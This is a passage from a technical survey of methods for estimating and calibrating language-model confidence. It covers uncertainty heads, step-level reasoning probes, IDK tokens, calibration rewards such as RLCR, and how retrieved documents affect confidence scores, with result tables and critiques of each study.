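Obeso and colleagues also ran each model's LoRA probe on text written by other models. The probe's AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Larger models made better detectors regardless of which model wrote the text. These results fit the finding by Kapoor and colleagues that one model can judge another's answers. They suggest that the probes depend more on how plausible a text looks to a knowledgeable reader than on internal signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote it.

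### Scoring steps of reasoning

A long solution to a maths problem also has many parts, but one bad step can ruin everything after it. Developers often check steps with a process reward model, a separate language model that grades each step from its text and typically has 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Reasoning with Confidence*) replaces this model with a head of fewer than 10 million parameters. The design closely follows the Shelmanov head, but averages features over the tokens of a step instead of a claim.

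Ni and colleagues had the language model write three solutions to each of 10,800 maths problems. A judge, either the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 or the same model that had written the solutions, then labelled every step as correct or incorrect. They describe the version in which the model judges its own solutions as self-supervised, but it still depends on solved problems because the judge was given the correct answer to each one. Labelling cost $200 in total, and training took four GPU-hours.

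The table shows PR-AUC for detecting wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Both heads below learned from the model's own labels, and all training was on maths.

| Method | Maths | Planning and general knowledge | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Sequence probability | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Best process reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Head on attention and logits | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
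| Head on hidden states | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

The largest graders keep a small lead in maths, while the heads do better on planning trips, meetings and calendars. Ni and colleagues suggest that graders with billions of parameters overfit to maths. In an interview for MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), co-author Shelmanov also attributed the difference to confidence being more or less universal across domains. The two kinds of score also contain different information, and a logistic regression that combined the attention-based head with one of the strongest graders reached a PR-AUC of 0.674 on GSM8K, compared with 0.613 for the grader alone and 0.594 for the head alone.

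Here hidden states worked better than attention, the reverse of the result for biographies. The larger training set may be one reason. This head was trained on about 32,000 solutions, whereas the biography head was trained on 3,300 texts and overfit when it used hidden states. The tasks also differ, so neither result shows which signal is better in general.

DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the test labels. It agreed with human annotators on 95% of steps in one check and about 90% in another. But it marked only about 6% of GSM8K steps as wrong, so a labeling error rate of even a few percent could account for a large share of those.

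Detecting bad steps is useful mainly if it leads to better answers. In the first version of the study, Ni and colleagues sampled five or ten solutions per problem and picked the one whose worst step had the highest score. On average over the eight tests, a single solution was right 59.8% of the time. Picking with the attention-based head trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels raised this to 62.8%, compared with 61.5% for the best process reward models and 62.7% for sequence probability, which needs no training. Sequence probability did well mostly because of trip planning, where choosing the solution with the fewest steps did even better. In maths, the head had a small advantage over sequence probability, 89.0% to 88.2%. A large gain in PR-AUC on steps therefore led to only a very small gain in final accuracy.

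Speed is a clearer benefit. MBZUAI reports that the head ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than the graders in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best after each step. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a related predictor that uses attention-head activations to steer the model towards more reliable steps as it writes.

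### A Persian medical version

Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *Gaokerena*, adapted the Shelmanov head to two Persian medical models derived from the 8-billion-parameter Aya-Expanse. One was trained further on medical texts, and the other on reasoning about exam questions.

Results on an Iranian medical exam gave a practical reason to avoid repeated sampling. Three models each answered the exam's 168 questions five times. The medically trained Gaokerena model gave the same answer all five times on only 10 questions, compared with 44 for the original Aya-Expanse, although Gaokerena was more accurate (38.7% against 34.5%). A third model, Med-Gemma, never changed an answer, so measuring confidence by agreement among samples would have given every answer full confidence, although 37.5% were correct.

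Ghassabi and colleagues first tried translating the English training data, but the claims no longer lined up with the right tokens, so they built a new dataset in Persian. Each Gaokerena model answered the same 1,600 medical questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled the more than 54,000 claims each model produced. About 18% were hallucinations. The heads take as input the four highest token probabilities and the attention to the three previous tokens.

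| | Medical-text model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance PR-AUC | 0.210 | 0.175 |
| PR-AUC | 0.482 | 0.465 |
| AUROC | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Share of wrong claims flagged | 58% | 81% |
| Share of flags that were right | 45% | 30% |

The design clearly works to some extent in another language and a specialised field. But the comparison is only with chance, so it doesn't show that the head does better than CCP or a simple token probability. Ghassabi and colleagues also caution that each test set contains just 50 responses, and that claims from the same response tend to be right or wrong together. The difference between the two heads could easily be noise.

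They call the head's output "calibrated", but they report only ranking measures and classification results at one threshold. The classification results suggest that the output is poorly calibrated. For the reasoning model, the shares in the table imply that the head flagged about 807 of 1,687 claims. If it used the usual threshold of 0.5, each of those claims got an error probability above 50%, yet only 30% of them were wrong. A gap of at least 20 percentage points on nearly half the claims puts the ECE at about 0.10 or more. The training weight of 4.53 for hallucinated claims is a likely cause, because it makes 0.5 the best output for a claim with only an 18% chance of being wrong.

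## The case for training the model to state its uncertainty

An uncertainty head produces its score outside the text, so users see it only if whoever runs the model also runs the head and displays the result. A model trained to write its uncertainty into the response shows it to everyone who reads the answer. Prompting alone can make a model state a confidence level, but training can also teach it when to express doubt. A model that states its confidence last can first reason about what might be wrong with its answer.

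### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a single new token, IDK, to the vocabulary and taught models to predict it where they would otherwise make a mistake. This requires no graded answers, because the training uses ordinary text, in which the correct next token is always known. If the model's top guess is wrong, the method moves a share $\lambda$ of the training target from the correct token to IDK:

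$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{\max_i p_i}\right)$$

Suppose the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.6 and the correct one 0.15. With the cap $\Pi$ at 0.5, the value Cohen and colleagues used, $\lambda$ is 0.375, so the target becomes 0.625 on the correct token and 0.375 on IDK. If the model's top guess is correct, $\lambda$ is zero and an extra penalty lowers the probability of IDK. Without these safeguards, models learned to predict IDK almost everywhere.

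The results below are for Mistral 7B after further training on about a billion tokens. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. PopQA's questions are built from database-style facts.

| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | PopQA precision | PopQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
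| Threshold on token probability | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| Agreement among samples | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| IDK token | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On PopQA, the three methods that can abstain have almost the same recall, so their precision can be compared directly. The IDK token has the highest precision, but the model lost about two fifths of its correct answers. Cohen and colleagues describe the loss of knowledge as small, which fits TriviaQA much better than PopQA.

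These results concern a single decision to answer or abstain, so they don't test calibration. The probability of IDK can't be read directly as the probability of an error, because its training target never exceeds one half. The token is also harder to use in long text, where it was so likely to appear that Cohen and colleagues ignored it when they tested the model on summaries.

### A marker during reasoning

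In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write `<uncertain>` at any reasoning step where it is uncertain about a fact. When asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born, the trained model names Alice Paul, then writes the marker because it is uncertain about her birthplace. A search system could then look up her birthplace before the model answers.

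The reward is 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $3.5p$ with the marker and

$$5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$$

without it. Using the marker pays when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. The marker is therefore a yes-or-no flag with a built-in threshold, and it can't distinguish an answer with a 10% chance of being right from one with a 50% chance.

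Averaged over six sets of factual questions, training raised the share of responses with the marker from 39% to 69%. The reported averages imply that the model flagged 82% of its wrong answers after training, up from 46%, but also 36% of its right answers, up from 3%. For a yes-or-no flag, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers left unflagged, which works out at 0.71 before training and 0.73 after. Training therefore mostly made the model use the marker more often.

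Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that gain may be due to formatting. The original model wrote the required final answer line in 59% of responses, compared with almost 100% after training. This difference also makes the AUROC comparison less exact.

Guo, Gu and colleagues use a small added probe, which reads hidden states around the first marker, to decide when to retrieve documents. Like an uncertainty head, that version of the system needs access to the model's internals.

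### Why honest reporting maximises the reward

A stated number can carry more information than a flag, but the usual reward for reasoning models, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignores it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

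$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also encourages the model to give its best answer.

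The Brier penalty alone wouldn't do this. A model could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of 0 and avoid any penalty. Log loss creates the same problem even with the correctness reward added. An honest model would then expect

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1, and Damani and colleagues show that other bounded proper scoring rules can work too.

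The proof establishes which behaviour the reward favours, but training may not produce that behaviour. In the gene experiment by Bereket and Leskovec, standard GRPO made the model overconfident even though the reward was a proper scoring rule. Damani and colleagues used a modified version of GRPO.

### Stated confidence against trained classifiers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the prompts, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally its confidence.

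They compared this model with one they trained only on correctness, and used several methods to estimate the second model's confidence. The strongest method was a classifier made by fine-tuning another complete copy of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Confidence estimate | AUROC, HotpotQA | Brier, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, trained on correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
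| Average token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier, log loss | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness was right 63.0% of the time, and the scores in its row are what it would get by stating 100% for every answer. RLCR scored much better, with accuracy 0.9 points lower. On HotpotQA, most of the improvement is in calibration. Stating 63% for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.23, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. The average token probability ranks answers better than RLCR does, so it might have matched or beaten RLCR with a recalibration map, but Damani and colleagues did not test that.

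The evidence for RLCR is stronger on the other six datasets. Its AUROC is 0.68, well ahead of the next best, and recalibrating the scores on each dataset with an increasing function could not close that gap. Its ECE of 0.21 is still too high to take its stated confidences at face value. When the model gave several different answers to the same question on unfamiliar datasets, its confidences in them tended to add up to more than 1, although only one answer could be right.

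In maths, RLCR did no better than the separate classifier. Both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. RLCR reached 0.78 only after brief supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1.

The written analysis improves calibration, but the calibration reward matters more. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

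### Llama-3-8B before and after training

Guo, Gu and colleagues also trained a model to state a number. Their reward is $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward multiplied out. They report these results for Llama-3-8B:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.869 | 0.403 |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
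| Log loss | 4.987 | 0.498 |

The first ECE is inconsistent with the rest of its column, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 0.52 before training. In the study's other results, ECE after training ranges from 0.036 to 0.133, and each result comes from a single training run. The model clearly became much less overconfident, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

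After training, the model's stated confidence also better distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.166, better than the 0.230 it would have received by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy. In a separate check with repeated samples, the correlation between stated confidence and the share of correct samples rose from 0.18 to 0.52.

This study includes recalibrated baselines, which many studies in this area lack. On 500 questions, the original model's ECE was 0.357. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.185 with a single temperature and to 0.166 with a temperature that varied with features of the response. The trained model's ECE was 0.036. However, temperature scaling is a weak baseline here because the original model answered only 24.5% of these questions correctly and a temperature, unlike Platt scaling, can't move a confidence of 0.9 below 0.5.

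Guo, Gu and colleagues then used each signal to decide when to retrieve documents. The model with stated confidence retrieved for fewer questions than the model with the marker (48% versus 61%) and had slightly higher accuracy (41.6% versus 40.9%).

### How deeply each signal changes the model

Guo, Gu and colleagues compared the hidden states of each trained model with those of the original at the position where the signal appears. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the geometry of the two sets of states is, meaning whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. A value of 1 means the geometry is identical.

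CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer after training on stated confidence but fell progressively in the later layers after training on the marker, even though the weights of both models had changed by similar amounts and in similar places. Training on stated confidence mainly changed the output probabilities for the confidence digit, whereas training on the marker changed them for both the marker and the words around it.

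Guo, Gu and colleagues conclude that the original model already contains information about its confidence and that training only makes it express this information more accurately, whereas the marker requires a new internal state. The first conclusion fits the evidence from uncertainty heads, which can detect signs of correctness in a frozen model. But the contrast may partly reflect how familiar each task was to the model. The original model already wrote a usable confidence in 99.6% of its answers, so training only had to change the number.

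Guo, Gu and colleagues also swapped hidden states between models. Swaps at random positions in the reasoning had a larger effect than swaps at the confidence digit, which had almost none. This suggests that the model computes its confidence as it reasons, but they consider the evidence tentative because each swap changed only one token's state.

### Entropy as a training target

A right-or-wrong label gives a model very little information about how confident it should have been. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace it with a graded target:

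1. Sample several answers to each training question and turn each into an embedding.
2. Build a matrix of similarities between the answers and compute its von Neumann entropy, $-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1. The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same and $\ln K$ if $K$ answers are completely unrelated.
3. Use Platt scaling on held-out graded answers to turn the entropy into a probability of error, $u_{\text{cal}}$.
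4. Show the model a question with its own answer, have it reason about its uncertainty and state an error probability $u$, and reward it with GRPO.

The reward is

$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\; |u - u_{\text{cal}}|)$$

Penalizing the absolute gap between the model's stated probability and the target encourages exaggeration when the target is a yes-or-no outcome. Here the target is itself a probability, so a model that can predict it minimizes the penalty by reporting it.

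Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions from search-engine users, and also tested it on GSM8K. The Brier row is for a model trained on right-or-wrong labels instead.

| Training | ECE, trained datasets | AUROC, trained datasets | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 34.2% | 0.662 | 22.3% | 0.622 |
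| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.834 | 33.3% | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 7.2% | 0.815 | 3.2% | 0.667 |

The two trained models rank answers about equally well, so the entropy target's advantage is in calibration. Applying a recalibration map to the Brier model might have removed that advantage on the familiar datasets. The low ECE on GSM8K is more impressive because the training data contained no maths problems, but this result comes from one model on one dataset.

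Jenane and colleagues did not report how well the Platt-scaled entropy itself performs, so it's unclear how much worse the model's imitation of it is. The imitation is faster, because a user needs one extra response rather than many samples. But it also misses the same errors as sampling methods, because training teaches the model to state a low chance of error for wrong answers that it repeats every time.

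### Restricting training to ambiguity directions

Some questions are uncertain because they have more than one reading. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) average the differences between a model's hidden states for ambiguous sentences and for clarified versions of them. They then fine-tune the model with LoRA and penalise changes to its hidden states in directions other than that of the average difference. They call this method DART (Direction-Aligned Regularization for Tuning).

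On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, DART reduced a smoothed version of ECE for Llama-3.3-70B from 0.543 to 0.090. LoRA without the penalty reached 0.127, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain. These results use confidences computed from token probabilities. The model's stated confidences were much less well calibrated and generally improved less, so DART is better evidence for changing the model than for having it state its confidence.

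### Turning a confidence into words

Many people find "probably" easier to use than 0.7. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, adjust the wording of an answer to match a calibrated confidence, without training the model that wrote it:

1. Estimate the confidence from the answer's wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 samples. The estimate is a distribution, whose spread represents disagreement, for example among readers.
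2. Correct its mean with Platt scaling, fitted on graded answers.
3. Search a list of hedging expressions for the five that convey the closest level of confidence.
4. Have a second language model rewrite the answer with those expressions as a guide.

The method retrieves a phrase such as "it may be" rather than evidence about the question. The phrase can make a wrong answer sound suitably doubtful but can't correct it. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, by contrast, might look up a passage from *The Merchant of Venice* to find out whom Launcelot Gobbo serves.

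Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five models. When it started from agreement among samples, it reduced the calibration error of the wording by an average of 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. However, the test used three small language models in place of human readers. The same three models scored both the hedging expressions for the list and the rewritten answers, so the test partly measures whether the method matches its own scale. Yeh and colleagues did check these models against human ratings in a separate benchmark.

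### What the model gains and loses compared with a head

Once a developer has trained a model to state its confidence in text, any customer or program that receives the response can read the number without needing token probabilities, hidden states or a second model. The developer still needs access to the weights for training, and could also use that access to attach a head and show its score to users, as Kapoor and colleagues did in their user study. The more distinctive advantage is that the model can reason about its uncertainty, which improved RLCR's calibration but also more than doubled the length of its responses.

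The main drawback is that training changes the model that writes the answers, whereas a head on a frozen model leaves them unchanged. RLCR barely affected accuracy on HotpotQA, but the supervised stage that made it competitive in maths sharply reduced accuracy on five unrelated datasets. The resulting model was right 43.8% of the time on those datasets, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only on correctness. Damani and colleagues suspect that the supervised stage made the model forget some of what it knew. Guo, Gu and colleagues saw a smaller loss when they used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama to state its confidence, with accuracy falling from 24.5% to between 21.1% and 22.4%.

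Stated numbers can also be coarse. In one test, the trained Llama model used only seven different confidence values across 500 questions, so many answers were tied. A head outputs a continuous score and rarely produces ties.

Jenane and colleagues avoid the risk to accuracy by putting everything the model learns about uncertainty into a LoRA adapter. The model writes its answer with the adapter off, then assesses that answer with the adapter on. This is close to the LoRA + Prompt version of calibration-tuning, except that the model writes out its reasoning and a number instead of giving a probability for a single token. The method leaves the answers unchanged and gives users a confidence estimate they can read, but it requires a second response for every answer.

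## What retrieved text does to a model's confidence

Researchers developed most post-hoc confidence scores on prompts that contain only a question. Retrieved documents can change both the answer and the model's confidence in it. The effect on the scores' reliability depends mainly on whether the documents contain the answer. When they do, calibration often improves, largely because the model was overconfident and its accuracy rises. When they don't, sampled answers can agree more closely without being right more often.

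Kadavath and colleagues had already found that a Wikipedia article in the prompt raised P(IK), but every article in their test was relevant to its question. Later studies also tried irrelevant ones.

### Irrelevant documents can lower measured uncertainty

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven post-hoc scores on two older models, Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B. They used about 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions without supplied passages. For each question they sampled ten answers to measure uncertainty, and graded the model's most likely answer by exact string match.

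The documents ranged from useless ones, drawn at random from the collection, to ideal ones, chosen to contain the answer (for PopQA, the summary of the relevant Wikipedia page). Between these extremes, the researchers used documents from three ordinary retrievers: BM25, which matches keywords; Contriever, which compares embeddings; and BM25 followed by a model that reorders its results.

One of the seven scores, the degree-matrix score, is easy to interpret. If $a_{ij}$ is the similarity between answers $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1, and $B$ is the number of answers, then

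$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}$$

It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 0.9 if they have nothing in common. The table gives its average over each set of questions.

| Model and questions | No document | Random document | Contriever | Ideal document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, NQ-open | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Llama2-chat, TriviaQA | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
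| Llama2-chat, PopQA | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, NQ-open | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

A random document lowered the score in every row without making the answers more accurate. On PopQA, Mistral's score fell from 0.48 to 0.05, slightly lower than with documents from Contriever. On TriviaQA, however, the degree-matrix score barely moved, and the entropy over answer strings rose from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama2-chat and from 0.96 to 1.08 for Mistral.

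The drop seems to come from questions where the document changed the answer. When Llama2-chat kept the same answer on NQ-open despite a random document, its average score rose from 0.265 to 0.333. Since the average over all questions fell, it must have fallen on those where the answer changed. In those cases the model repeated its new answer more consistently than its old one.

Part of the drop may also come from the instructions. The prompt without a document only said to answer the question, while the prompt with a document asked for at most ten tokens, and short answers have less room to differ. None of the reported settings uses the ten-token instruction without a document, so it's hard to say how much of the drop is due to the document itself.

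The scores also became less useful for finding errors. AUROC often fell when the researchers added documents, except with the ideal document.

### Five rules for how uncertainty should change

To explain these failures, Soudani and colleagues proposed five axioms for how uncertainty should respond to a document. Their example pairs a question about the name of Manchester United's stadium with a passage that correctly says the club moved to Old Trafford in 1910. The last column shows how Llama2-chat's average degree-matrix score changed on NQ-open, with the ideal document for the first four axioms and a random one for the fifth.

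| | Situation | Example | Uncertainty should | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer stays the same and the document supports it | Old Trafford both times | Fall | 0.270 to 0.035 |
| 2 | The answer stays the same and the document contradicts it | Wembley both times | Rise | 0.299 to 0.069 |
| 3 | The answer changes from one the document contradicts to one it supports | Wembley, then Old Trafford | Fall | 0.488 to 0.051 |
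| 4 | The answer changes from one the document supports to one it contradicts | Old Trafford, then Wembley | Rise | 0.308 to 0.123 |
| 5 | The answer stays the same and the document is irrelevant | The stadium passage with a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* | Stay about the same | 0.265 to 0.333 |

Uncertainty falls in almost every case, so existing scores satisfy the first and third axioms but mostly fail the second and fourth. Exceptions include entropy over answer strings on TriviaQA, which rises when a right answer turns into a wrong one. Results on the fifth axiom are mixed. All seven scores satisfied it for Mistral on PopQA but not on the other two datasets.

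The test probably overstates the failures somewhat, because it counts any answer that doesn't match the reference string as contradicted by the document. A fall in uncertainty is appropriate when such an answer is a correct paraphrase.

A score can also break the axioms and still be calibrated. Suppose documents raise a model's accuracy from 40% to 80%, and an estimator gives every answer 0.4 before retrieval and 0.8 after it. The estimator is perfectly calibrated both times, but its uncertainty falls on every question, including those where the model was right before and is wrong now, so it violates the second and fourth axioms every time. The axioms mainly test discrimination. Calibration can't justify the drop in uncertainty with random documents, though, because they did not raise accuracy.

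### A correction that uses support from the document

Soudani and colleagues used the axioms to design a correction, which turns an ordinary post-hoc score into an evidence-conditioned estimate. Let $r_1$ be the answer without documents, $r_2$ the answer with them, and $U$ the raw uncertainty of $r_2$. The corrected uncertainty is

$$U_{\text{cal}} = (k_4 - \alpha)\,U, \qquad \alpha = k_1 E(r_1,r_2) + k_2 R(r_1) + k_3 R(r_2)$$

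where $E$ measures whether the two answers mean the same and $R$ measures how well the retrieved text supports an answer. Both run from 0 to 1.

They tried three versions of $R$. One uses an entailment model, like the one that groups answers for semantic entropy. Another uses MiniCheck, a small model trained to check a statement against a document. The third counts the answer tokens whose probabilities change when the document is in the prompt, so it measures how much the document influences the answer rather than how well it supports it. They chose the weights by searching, on 300 validation questions per dataset, for values that satisfied the axioms and gave a high AUROC. The chosen values for both the entailment model and MiniCheck were $k_1 = 0.05$, $k_2 = 0.05$, $k_3 = 0.90$ and $k_4 = 1.20$.

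Suppose the answer stays the same after retrieval and has a raw uncertainty of 0.6. If the document supports it with a score of 0.95, then

$$\alpha = 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.9525$$

and the corrected uncertainty is $0.2475 \times 0.6 \approx 0.149$. If the support is only 0.05, $\alpha$ is 0.0975 and the corrected uncertainty is $1.1025 \times 0.6 \approx 0.662$. The multiplier varies from answer to answer, so the correction can reorder them.

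The table shows AUROC for Llama2-chat with documents from Contriever, before and after the MiniCheck correction. The eigenvalue score is a graded count of the different meanings in the sampled answers.

| Score | NQ-open | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over answer strings | 0.649 to 0.699 | 0.682 to 0.719 | 0.616 to 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.675 to 0.759 | 0.734 to 0.798 | 0.638 to 0.725 |
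| Eigenvalue score | 0.639 to 0.736 | 0.700 to 0.783 | 0.624 to 0.722 |

These large gains bring AUROC with retrieval to about the level without it or higher. The version of $R$ based on influence did much worse and slightly lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy on all three datasets. Knowing that a document affected the answer doesn't help unless we also know whether the document supports it.

Soudani and colleagues evaluate what they call a calibration function by AUROC and by how many answers satisfy the axioms. The main results include no ECE or Brier score, so they show a gain in discrimination rather than calibration. They also don't include results for MiniCheck's support score on its own. That score for the final answer has by far the largest weight in the formula, so it might account for most of the improvement without any sampling.

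The results also don't show that satisfying the axioms raises AUROC. With semantic entropy on NQ-open, the MiniCheck correction lowered the share of relevant answers that satisfy the second axiom from 33.8% to 32.5%, yet AUROC rose by 0.084. The formula can do little to satisfy that axiom because it can raise the uncertainty of an unchanged answer by at most 15%. In the earlier table, the average score for unchanged wrong answers fell from 0.299 before retrieval to 0.069 after it. Raising 0.069 by 15% gives 0.079, which is still far below 0.299.

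#### If the document is wrong

The axioms assume that the retrieved text is true and doesn't contradict itself. This is reasonable for the three datasets, where the documents come from sources such as Wikipedia, but it is a strong assumption for the open web.

Suppose a false passage names Wembley as Manchester United's stadium and the model changes its answer from Old Trafford to Wembley. The raw uncertainty is again 0.6, and the support score is 0.95 for the new answer and 0.05 for the old one. Then $\alpha$ is $0.0025 + 0.855 = 0.8575$, and the correction lowers the uncertainty of the wrong answer to about 0.21. If the model instead correctly keeps Old Trafford, the correction raises its uncertainty to 0.662. With a false document, the correction therefore makes the ranking worse. The formula estimates faithfulness, which is a proxy for correctness only when the sources are reliable.

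### Agreement caused by a repeated retrieval error

Sampling more answers doesn't necessarily reveal a retrieval error, because each sample may use the same bad documents. If $c$ stands for the set of documents that the system retrieves, the probability of an answer $r$ to a question $q$ is

$$P(r \mid q) = \sum_c P(r \mid q, c)\,P(c \mid q)$$

When a system almost always retrieves the same set of documents, repeated samples show only how much its answer varies given those documents. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, calls the resulting failure retrieval-state lock-in. In one example, a system is asked which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian structure, honours. The correct answer is Seti I, but the system retrieves material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and answers "Ramesses II" in all five samples.

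Lock-in can also occur when every search finds nothing usable and the model answers from memory. In both cases, agreement among the samples makes a wrong answer look certain.

Julka measured the share of wrong answers that showed no disagreement across five samples, using six sets of medical and general questions. The share was 59% with dense retrieval, which finds passages by comparing embeddings, and 42% with a system that retrieves from a knowledge graph, a network of entities connected by labelled relations. Agreement can't distinguish these errors from the most certain right answers. The correction by Soudani and colleagues multiplies an existing score, so it can't help when that score is exactly zero, as the degree-matrix score is when all answers match.

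Not all of these errors are lock-in, and Julka presents the percentages as upper bounds. A model can also repeat a false belief despite having good documents. Five samples can also agree by chance. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.85, all five samples will give it 44% of the time, but all of twenty samples would give it only 4% of the time.

Checking the documents directly catches many of the errors that agreement misses. One of Julka's checks has an entailment model compare the answer with each of $K$ retrieved passages. If $n_E$ passages imply the answer and $n_C$ contradict it, the risk score is

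$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl(1 - \frac{n_E - n_C}{K}\Bigr)$$

If one of ten passages implies the answer and four contradict it, the score is 0.65. If no passage implies or contradicts the answer, the score is 0.5. In the Osireion example, this check raised a warning because some retrieved passages contradicted "Ramesses II". A separate check looks for a path in the graph from the question to the answer. It found one and raised no warning.

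A rule that accepted an answer only when agreement, the passages and the graph all indicated low risk had a precision of 91.9%, compared with 69.7% for accepting everything. Precision was 81.6% outside the clinical dataset used for tuning. The rule accepted only 7.7% of answers, including about one in ten of the correct ones, so it is more useful for picking out a few especially safe answers than for attaching a confidence to each answer.

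### Supporting and irrelevant documents in medical questions

Whether retrieval improves calibration is a separate question, and answering it requires scores that are meant as probabilities. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They gave nine models multiple-choice medical questions and used the normalised probability of the chosen option as the confidence. In place of search results, they inserted either the dataset's own explanation of the correct answer or three explanations that belonged to other questions. The models are now old, but few later studies separate relevant from irrelevant text so cleanly.

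They measured adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that avoids bins with very few answers. The table covers four of the models on 2,206 questions from MedMCQA, with the text placed between the question and the options.

| Model | Accuracy: no text / supporting / irrelevant | Calibration error: no text / supporting / irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 38% / 76% / 28% | 2.2% / 23.9% / 10.8% |
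| Phi-3.5 | 52% / 88% / 39% | 5.6% / 7.6% / 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49% / 89% / 41% | 12.1% / 7.0% / 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60% / 93% / 45% | 4.0% / 8.8% / 18.7% |

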